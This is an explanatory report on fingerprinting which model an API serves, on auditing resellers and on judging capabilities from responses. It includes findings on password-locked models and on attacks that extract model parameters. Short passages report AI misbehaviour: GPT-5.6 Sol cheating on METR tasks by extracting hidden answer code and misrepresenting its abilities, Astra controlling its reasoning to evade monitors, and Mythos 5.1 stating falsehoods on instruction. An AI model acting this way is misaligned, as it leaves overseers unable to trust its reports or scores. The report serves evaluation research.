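LIDAR identified the correct model out of 24 between 91% and 99% of the time in three harnesses. LLMmap, which wasn't designed for agents, did so only 45% to 57% of the time on the same models. LIDAR needs separate reference runs for each harness, so an auditor has to know which harness the agent uses.

Identification was less reliable when the model might not be on the list. Wang and colleagues reduced the list to 16 models, used four others to tune a detector for unlisted models and tested it on the remaining four. LIDAR wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of the runs by unlisted models to a listed one. It accepted the run and named the correct model in only 71% to 76% of the runs by listed models. LLMmap wrongly attributed at least 90% of the unlisted models' runs to a listed model, but it had not been given the four extra models to learn from.

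Wang and colleagues allow three verdicts on a provider's claim about which model is answering. A match with the claimed model supports the claim, a match with another model contradicts it, and if no model matches well, the identity remains unknown.

An observer may be able to identify a model without questioning it. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy computer systems that require an attacking agent to write something, such as a record of changes, before it can get a password. The researchers identified the model from what it wrote and any name it gave, with 90% to 92% accuracy among 15 candidates. When they told agents to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the model.

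### What disturbs a fingerprint

Most applications put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Parikh tested how this affects identification of 14 models, using 31 questions with two answers each. Without a system prompt, he identified the model 98% of the time. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant." reduced this to 89%, and a prompt that named the assistant Ava reduced it to 86%. Using four answers per question raised these two figures to 94% and 91%.

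Real applications often have much longer instructions. To handle these, AdaptPrint first asks the service a question in its field. It then gives the candidate models the same question, has them continue the service's answer, asks follow-up questions, and picks the candidate whose responses are most similar to the service's. Across 18 system prompts and 27 candidates, it chose correctly 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more than the method Li and colleagues compared it with.

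Random sampling and differences between providers both make small sets of answers unreliable. In Bruckner's data, the median divergence was 0.140 between two sets of answers from the same deployment, 0.227 between two providers of the same model and 0.463 between different models. Ten of 34 pairs of providers were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. That threshold is too low to support Bruckner's description of these providers as further apart than two different models typically are.

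Reference answers also go out of date when models are updated. Parikh found that models' most common answers matched on 89% of questions after gaps of weeks to three months, but a provider can replace the model behind a name at any time. References can also be wrong from the start. On the day of Parikh's audit, four of ten ordinary requests for Llama 4 Maverick through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, went to an endpoint that was running a different model.

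### Audits of resellers

Parikh tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter for a total of $7.20. In 92 cases, the answers matched the claimed model best. An endpoint supposedly serving Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of 94 possible matches. Two of the endpoint's three replies about its name also gave it as Gemma 4.

The bills were stronger evidence, because different families of models usually divide text into tokens differently, so the same message has a different token count. For three test messages, the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens. These counts matched Gemma 4's exactly, while genuine Maverick endpoints charged for 15, 40 and 21. The provider maintained that it was running Meta's official release but didn't explain the token counts. The endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter by 20 October 2026.

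The other three mismatches were less clear. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2, but so did genuine K2.5 endpoints when Parikh turned reasoning off. He couldn't determine which models the other two endpoints were running. One was Mistral's own API, and its answers were closest to those of a newer Mistral model in two of three runs.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service isn't available, without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers, and used LLMmap to test eight models on each of three popular services.

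| Claimed model | Closest match, service A | Closest match, service E | Closest match, service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | as claimed | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as claimed |
| GPT-5 mini | as claimed | as claimed | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | as claimed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | as claimed | as claimed | as claimed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | as claimed | as claimed | as claimed |
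| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as claimed | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as claimed | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 46%, failed to match the claimed model. Chance errors can't explain that many. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the claimed model. At that rate, 24 endpoints would produce less than one false flag on average. LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions, while *Model Equality Testing* missed about 19%.

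The table is weaker evidence about which models the services were running. The substitutes in the controlled test were all on LLMmap's list of models, so the test doesn't show how LLMmap handles an unlisted one. GLM-4-9B may just be the listed model closest to whatever was answering as GPT-5. Some mismatches are also hard to explain as fraud, since a reseller wouldn't save money by running GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini.

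A match doesn't guarantee that an endpoint performs as well as the official service either. All three endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, yet they averaged only 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own API. This was the largest drop in quality that the researchers found. A different reasoning setting might explain it, or a service might have sent different requests to different models.

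The failure rate was much lower on OpenRouter, at 4 in 96, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenRouter discloses which provider handles a request, and Parikh tested only open-weight models there. Zhang and colleagues tested only three shadow services and don't extend the result to the other 14.

### Weaker clues

The simplest approach is to ask the model its name. The answer can be wrong because the provider can put any name in the system prompt, or the model can repeat a name from its training text. One of the endpoints that Parikh couldn't identify replied that it was a DeepSeek model, and its token counts fitted DeepSeek. But its visible reasoning included the line "You are a large language model, trained by Google", followed by a discussion of whether it could call itself Gemma. Parikh treats the reasoning as weak evidence, since models sometimes invent the instructions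 they report.

Token counts are better at ruling models out than at identifying them. The token counts billed by the Maverick endpoint were hard to reconcile with Maverick, but they would have fitted any model that splits text the way Gemma 4 does. Mistral's two releases share a tokenizer, so Parikh couldn't use the counts to determine which one its API was running. An added prompt also changes the count, but it can usually be recognised because it adds the same number of tokens to every message.

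A knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, reduces the number of possible models in the same way. Observers can test for a suspected cutoff by asking about events before and after it, but several developers may have trained models on data up to the same month. The date a model gives for today doesn't help, because it can be supplied on the server's side. This happened in Parikh's test, where GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the current date even though he hadn't supplied it.

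Such clues can mislead, as they did with Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on OpenRouter in March 2026. Many developers guessed that it was DeepSeek's next flagship. Reuters reported that the model gave May 2025 as its cutoff, the same as DeepSeek's chatbot. Xiaomi then revealed that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. The cutoff was consistent with DeepSeek but didn't rule out other developers, and people considered only companies they expected to release a model.

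### Shared mistakes

Responses can also suggest whether one model descends from another. Shared mistakes are better evidence of this than shared correct answers, because unrelated models can learn the same facts. If two models each guess a founding year at random from 500 possibilities, they will agree about once in 500 guesses, so frequent agreement on wrong years suggests a common origin.

Li, who used obscure facts to estimate models' sizes, also counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. He reports that this distinguishes between models that share weights, models trained further from a common base, and models retrained from scratch.

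The number of mistakes two models share depends not only on whether they are related but also on how they respond when they don't know the answer. A model that declines to answer gives no wrong answers to compare. Suppose two closely related models would make the same mistake on 60 questions. If further training makes one of them decline to answer 85% of those questions, only nine shared mistakes remain, and the pair may look unrelated. Dividing by the number of questions both models answered would correct for this, but it leaves a small sample that may not be typical. Conversely, unrelated models that always guess may agree because they both choose popular answers, such as round years.

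Further training can also remove signs that one model was built from another. NVIDIA built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but in Bruckner's test that model's one-word answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Assigning each model to the family of the model with the most similar answers was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. A close match is therefore stronger evidence that two models are related than a poor match is that they are unrelated.

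### Information that readers can't see

Text can carry traces of a model that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any response that contained more than numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

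The trait generally didn't pass between different base models. For instance, a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano didn't pick up the teacher's preference. The trait did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial parameters.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start with parameters θ, and the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output changes by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of the output's rates of change with respect to the parameters. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters change by

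η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even one that has nothing to do with owls, moves the student in the teacher's general direction, or at least not away from it. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different initial parameters, because its *J* is different. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for a single small step, but their result doesn't guarantee that a given trait will transfer after full training.

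The student could only have learned the teacher's preference from the numbers, so the numbers must have contained information about it. By the data-processing inequality, they contained at least as much information about the teacher as the student's behaviour did. Yet the researchers couldn't reliably detect the preference by having other language models examine the numbers. A reader's failure to find a pattern in a text is therefore weak evidence that the text contains no information about the model that wrote it.

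Using this information requires a student that shares the teacher's starting point, and outsiders usually can't get one for a closed model. But some providers let customers train copies of their models without seeing the weights, and Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's service for this. If training on number lists from one model changes another model's preferences in this way, that is evidence that the two share an ancestor, even when both are closed.

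## Judging capabilities from responses

An observer who recognises a model can look up its test scores, but those scores may not match the performance the observer sees. The same model can do a task well or badly depending on the prompt, the software around it and the number of attempts. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing one.

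A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses to a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt for testing whether a model can translate French words could ask it to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. If a reasonable prompt exists but the tester doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from them.

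People also give models tools, repeated attempts and extra time to reason. Elicitation is everything a tester does to bring out what a model can do, and a claim about capability is incomplete without a description of it. A model's usual performance can fall short of its ability for trivial reasons. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

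### What a success shows

A model that writes a working program has shown that it can write that program, unless it succeeded through luck, a memorised answer or outside help.

Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out. A model that guesses on a test with four options per question has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of getting at least eight of ten questions right. Luck is harder to rule out when the model gets repeated attempts at the same question, because ten random guesses will include the right option 94% of the time. A success after many attempts is good evidence of capability only if a blind guess would almost never succeed, as with a long program or a proof.

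Memorised answers are harder to exclude, since outsiders can't search the training data. One remedy is to test the model on problems newer than its training data. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models had seen some of them in training, so it built a second set from vulnerabilities of June to August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff in April. Astra scored 100% on the original set and 39.0% on the new one, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The new problems may be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models had memorised. But Astra's score on the new set is firmer evidence of skill than its score on the original. Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it couldn't have memorised.

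A model can get outside help from a search engine, another model or a code interpreter. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzle games, gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code. For one maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find a route, plan fights and predict the movements of patrols. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The distinction matters to an observer who wants to compare models, though it may not matter to a customer who buys the whole system.

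### What a failure shows

Suppose a user gives a model the same task 100 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 100 failures would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance drops below 5% once *p* is above about 3%, so the user can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.3% would take about 1,000 failures in a row.

A rate of 2% is compatible with those 100 failures, and it can be high enough to be useful. Someone who makes 100 attempts at that rate will succeed at least once with a probability of

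1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A user who gave up after 20 attempts would have a 67% chance of seeing no successes. A capability with a low success rate is most useful when a computer can check the answers, because the user can discard the failures automatically. If somebody has to read 100 long proofs to find the two correct ones, the capability has little practical use.

The 3% bound also applies only to the conditions the user tested. A different prompt, an added tool or a higher reasoning setting could raise the success rate from nearly zero to nearly one, and no number of failures under the original conditions would rule this out.

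The 87% figure assumes that every attempt has the same 2% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. A model that averages 2% over a set of tasks might have a 2% chance on each task, or it might always solve one task in 50 and never solve the others. With 100 attempts per task, it would solve about 87% of the tasks in the first case and only 2% in the second.

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had an independent 55.9% chance per attempt, four attempts would have solved 96%. Some tasks must therefore have been easy for Sol and others nearly impossible, and extra attempts helped little on the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it could solve most of the tasks it missed at first when given more attempts.

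### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much elicitation can matter. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers could solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

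| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An observer who saw only the low-effort runs in the Standard harness would think the model was bad at these games. In the other harness, the model gets a nearly perfect score at the same setting. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098).

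The last row is odd because, according to LiteLLM, customers can't turn reasoning off for this model, and because the model scored better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. The score may be higher because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the notes, which that harness keeps.

OpenAI had noticed the problem earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI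 has an interest in this finding, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with it.

The Standard harness puts every company's model under the same conditions, so it is the better basis for comparing them. The Provider Adapter comes closer to what a customer can get from the model, and by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition it counts as reasonable elicitation, since it returns to the model only its own earlier thoughts. Comparing scores across the two can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

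### How to count cheating

Even when the harness stays the same, the score depends on what the tester counts as a success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a 50% time horizon. This is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run unattended.

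METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

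| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is right for someone who wants to know whether the model will do the work as instructed. But it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with software skills it didn't use, although breaking into a test environment also takes skill. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

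METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. Ordinary customers have less evidence, and those who accept a program because it passes the tests are applying the most generous of the three rules, usually without having chosen it.

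### Refusals and safeguards

A model may also fail at a task because its developer has blocked that kind of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5.1 is sold to the general public and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Estimates of width or size should be the same for both, but Fable 5.1 would look much weaker on a test of dangerous biology.

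A model's responses can greatly understate its capabilities. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept attacks for software vulnerabilities, but the version without production safeguards scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests that ability. A customer who ran the benchmark on the public version would mostly be measuring its refusals.

Some safeguards pass a request to another model instead of refusing it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A poor answer to such a request is evidence about Opus 4.8's capabilities, not Fable 5's. To know this, the observer would have to notice the switch, perhaps by fingerprinting the answer.

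Refusals can come from a filter around the model or from the model's own training, so removing one source may not stop them. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work. A version for professional defenders, without the system-level filters, responded to 2%, so removing the filters prevented very few refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version, responded to 95%.

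OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training Sol further, both to refuse less and to improve at tasks such as finding unknown vulnerabilities, so that last figure doesn't show what Sol could have done all along. It is also a response rate, which measures the model's willingness to respond and not how many of the responses were any good.

A safeguard is some evidence that a model has the ability being blocked, since a developer has little reason to block what a model can't do. But developers block more than they need to, so a refusal mainly shows what the developer has chosen to block. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its stronger cyber capabilities, and expects its classifiers, the programs that screen requests, to block some harmless ones.

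### Locking a capability on purpose

When a commercial model fails a task, outsiders rarely find out whether it was able to do it. Greenblatt and colleagues built models for which they knew the answer. They trained a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion.

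A user without the password sees a model that programs poorly. In the worst case, the imitation would be perfect, and no number of prompts without the password could distinguish the locked model from a weak one, so the user could not tell from its failures whether it lacks the ability.

The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password by training the model further. On tasks with long answers, such as programs and mathematical solutions, a single good example often restored most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had a different password.

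Training worked less well without good examples. In one method, the model attempted many problems, a program graded the attempts, and the model then trained on its best ones. This worked for coding, where the locked model's poor answers were sometimes right. It worked much worse for mathematics, where the model had hardly any correct answers to learn from because it was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solved a problem.

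The experiment shows that large hidden abilities are possible, but provides little evidence of how common they are. The researchers added the lock deliberately, and real models may fail for messier reasons. When they trained small models with the lock from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data. They also made no special effort to make the lock resist clever prompts, so the results don't show how hard it would be for an ordinary customer to get past one. Customers of most flagship models can only use prompts, so their failure to elicit an ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it than a developer's failure would be.

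### From one skill to another

Nobody can test a model on everything, so observers generalise. Someone who has seen a model solve hard physics problems expects it to be good at law too. Benchmark scores give solid support for this, because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 open models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other subjects. A single weighted average of the scores, the first principal component, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three components accounted for about 97%. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they fitted a relation between such scores and how well a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. This relation accurately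 predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent.

The pattern also appears in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found 80% for 14 models on 950 measures. The remaining 20% was not all measurement error, but it was spread over many small components and didn't form a second dimension.

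In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot to predict scores on each benchmark from scores on the others, for 96 model configurations with complete scores. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on tests of paid professional work and tool use. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

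These percentages exaggerate how well an observer can compare two current rivals. Leaderboards mix generally weak old models with generally strong new ones, so scores on different tests rise together. Suppose general ability contributes 8 units of variance to scores on each of two tests, and skills specific to that test contribute 2. The correlation between the tests is then 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8. Among models released in the same season, general ability might contribute only 2 units while the specific skills still contribute 2, and the correlation would fall to 0.5.

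Zhu found signs of this effect. Release date alone explained about half the variation in the main factor. When he removed the influence of release date from every benchmark, the factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate of this drop is imprecise enough that its margin of error includes zero.

Scores OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra show how uneven current models can be, even within one field. The first two tests in the table cover software work, and the others cover cybersecurity.

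| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.1% | 72.7% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 70% | not given |
| SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 55.9% | 12.5% | not given |

The four models are practically tied on DeepSWE. On Terminal-Bench, Astra scores three times as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 scores close to Sol on ExploitBench but far below it on SRE-Bench, though Claude's safeguards may have contributed to the low score.

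Some of this unevenness is systematic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes each model by a single capability number, which predicts benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, "Claudiness", which reflects strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. Someone who knows that a model comes from Anthropic could adjust the prediction accordingly, at least until a new generation of models changes the pattern.

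Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that models became more specialised once developers began training them to reason. On four benchmarks, the main component's share fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. However, the earlier group contained only eight models and the later one four. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and the larger and more recent samples still have one dominant factor.

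It also isn't clear what the factor is. Krakauer points out that scores could rise together because the models share a mechanism, learned from similar texts, or are better if they came later. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that principal components only summarise a table of scores and aren't a hypothesis the data could refute. This hardly matters for prediction as long as new models resemble the old ones, but it matters a good deal for a model whose developer trained it in an unusual way, because the correlations come from conventionally trained models.

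### Fluency and confidence

Fluency has become weak evidence of a model's capabilities because nearly all current models write smoothly, though users often still judge models by how their answers sound. If 99% of a strong model's answers read well and 95% of a weak model's do, a well-written answer multiplies the odds that the model is the strong one by only 1.04. A clumsy answer multiplies the odds that it is the weak one by five, but clumsy answers are rare.

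How confident a model sounds depends heavily on how its developer trained it to respond when it doesn't know something. In Li's tests of obscure facts, GPT-4.1 almost always guessed, while Claude Opus 4.7 often declined to answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 answers factual questions more often than Mythos 5 and gets more right and more wrong. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. A user who ranked the two by how readily they answer would probably have put Mythos 5.1 well ahead.

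A user can learn how informative a model's confidence is by recording how often its firm and hedged answers turn out to be right. If its firm answers to tax questions are right 95% of the time and its hedged ones 60%, the wording is useful evidence of whether its next tax answer is right. The same pattern may not hold for medical questions or for another model.

### Reasoning as evidence

A model's visible reasoning can show whether it succeeded through understanding or luck. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two earlier models that scored below 1% on the benchmark. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, but its notes showed that it had misunderstood what clicking did. The level happened to be passable despite that mistake. The mistake did matter on the second level, and the model never recovered from it.

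A model's reasoning can also suggest that it partly understood a task it failed. GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect in one game but kept switching to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A score of zero doesn't distinguish a model that never had the right idea from one that had it but didn't act on it, and the two might need different help.

Customers often can't get this evidence. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize had to run it again in another mode and ask for explicit descriptions. Those descriptions may differ from the reasoning behind the official score.

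A model's writing may also leave out what it does. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. It attributes this to Astra having more control over what it writes on simpler tasks and being able to solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of their reasoning. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

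As with answers, a correct and original step in a model's written reasoning is good evidence that the model can produce such a step, but a missing step is only weak evidence that it can't. This is especially true on easy problems, where a strong model may not need to write the step down.

### Asking the model

A model's description of its own abilities is the easiest evidence to get and among the least reliable. A model learns about language models largely from texts that people wrote before it existed, so it may describe the abilities of its predecessors. It also may not know which tools an application has connected to it. OpenAI says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely to misrepresent what it could do than Sol, an earlier model that did so fairly often.

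The company that runs an application can also influence what the model says it can do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to say something false when it judged the harm to be low. A shoe shop's assistant could deny that it can write code just because the shop wants it to talk about shoes instead. If a user can check the results of a task, giving the model the task takes about as long as asking whether it can do it, and provides much better evidence.

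## What providers can conceal, and at what cost

A provider can hide a capability only by withholding it, but it has more ways to hide evidence of a model's size and design. It can return fewer numbers, make them less precise, slow its replies or turn some customers away. An API would leak nothing only if its replies didn't depend on the model, so every practical measure leaves some information exposed, and most make the service worse for customers.

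### What OpenAI and Google changed in 2024

Carlini and colleagues first thought of their attack on the output matrix in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the providers that December and gave them the customary 90-day disclosure period. Google then changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

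The attack used logit bias to push unlikely tokens into the list of top log-probabilities. After OpenAI's change, a bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the log-probabilities that the API reported, according to a user in *Logit_bias does not work now*. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* found that OpenAI had also lengthened the list from five tokens to 20. Customers could still ban a word or force a choice between "yes" and "no", but they could no longer read the probabilities of specific answers too unlikely to make the list.

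After the change, the attack needed more requests but was still possible, because the choice of token reveals something about the logits. Suppose a token's logit is 3 below that of the most likely token. At temperature zero, a bias of 2 leaves the output unchanged and a bias of 4 changes it, so the gap is between 2 and 4. Each further request can halve that range. Carlini and colleagues refined this search until it took 3.7 requests per logit, about 15 times as many as when the API combined logit bias with five log-probabilities. Under simplified assumptions, they also calculated that any method would need at least about 1.5 to 3.6 requests per logit, depending on the precision, because a one-token reply carries little information.

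Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping all the possible outputs of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $16,000 without log-probabilities and about $500 with them. They thought removing logit bias altogether would be effective, because nobody then knew how to recover complete responses without it.

### Whether removing probabilities is enough

NightVision, which Ellis and colleagues published two years later, estimates a model's width without logit bias, so removing that setting doesn't fully hide the width. But the earlier attack gave exact widths for at most $800, whereas NightVision is off by 23% on average and would cost about $3.2 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's input price. Removing logit bias therefore comes close to preventing most observers from learning a model's width.

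Ellis and colleagues assumed an API that reports the log-probability of each generated token, but some APIs have since become more restrictive. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities. The reply was that this was intended and applied to all the 3.X models. Without this data, NightVision would be unable to estimate these models' width, or their depth, because its depth estimate depends on width.

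OpenAI's policy on log-probabilities is harder to establish. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but gave server errors when asked for two or more alternatives. The errors may indicate a fault rather than a policy, and another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, stated in a 2025 list that reasoning models support neither log-probabilities nor logit bias.

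An API that lists several log-probabilities reveals some design information even if it doesn't offer logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues use the fact that every log-probability in a list is a logit minus the same constant. They search for a constant that, when added to every entry, gives only numbers that a given format, such as 16-bit, can represent. They could tell four formats apart with one request, and found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and GPT-4o used 16-bit logits.

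Customers lose more from these restrictions than from the 2024 changes. When Google introduced log-probabilities to Vertex AI, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gave the example of a program that sorts restaurant reviews. The model labels an ambiguous review "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, which is a probability of about 98%. A program can accept such labels automatically and send those below 90% to a person. Without log-probabilities, it could send each review to the model 20 times and count the labels. That costs 20 times as much, and at a true probability of 90% the estimate would still typically be off by about 7 percentage points. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user on OpenAI's forum asks for another way to score confidence.

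### Noise, decoys and rate limits

A provider could add random errors to log-probabilities instead of removing them, but small errors don't help. When Carlini and colleagues stored LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which makes its logits less exact, they found its width just as easily.

Larger errors make the output matrix harder to recover, but they also make the reported numbers less accurate for customers. If the true probability of one of two labels is 90%, an error of 0.5 in the gap between their logits would make it look like 85% or 94%. The error also has to be the same each time a user repeats a prompt, or the user could average it away. If the provider changes only the reported numbers, a user can still estimate the true probabilities by sampling repeatedly and counting how often each token appears. Adding the errors before the model picks a token would prevent this,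 but it would change the text every customer gets.

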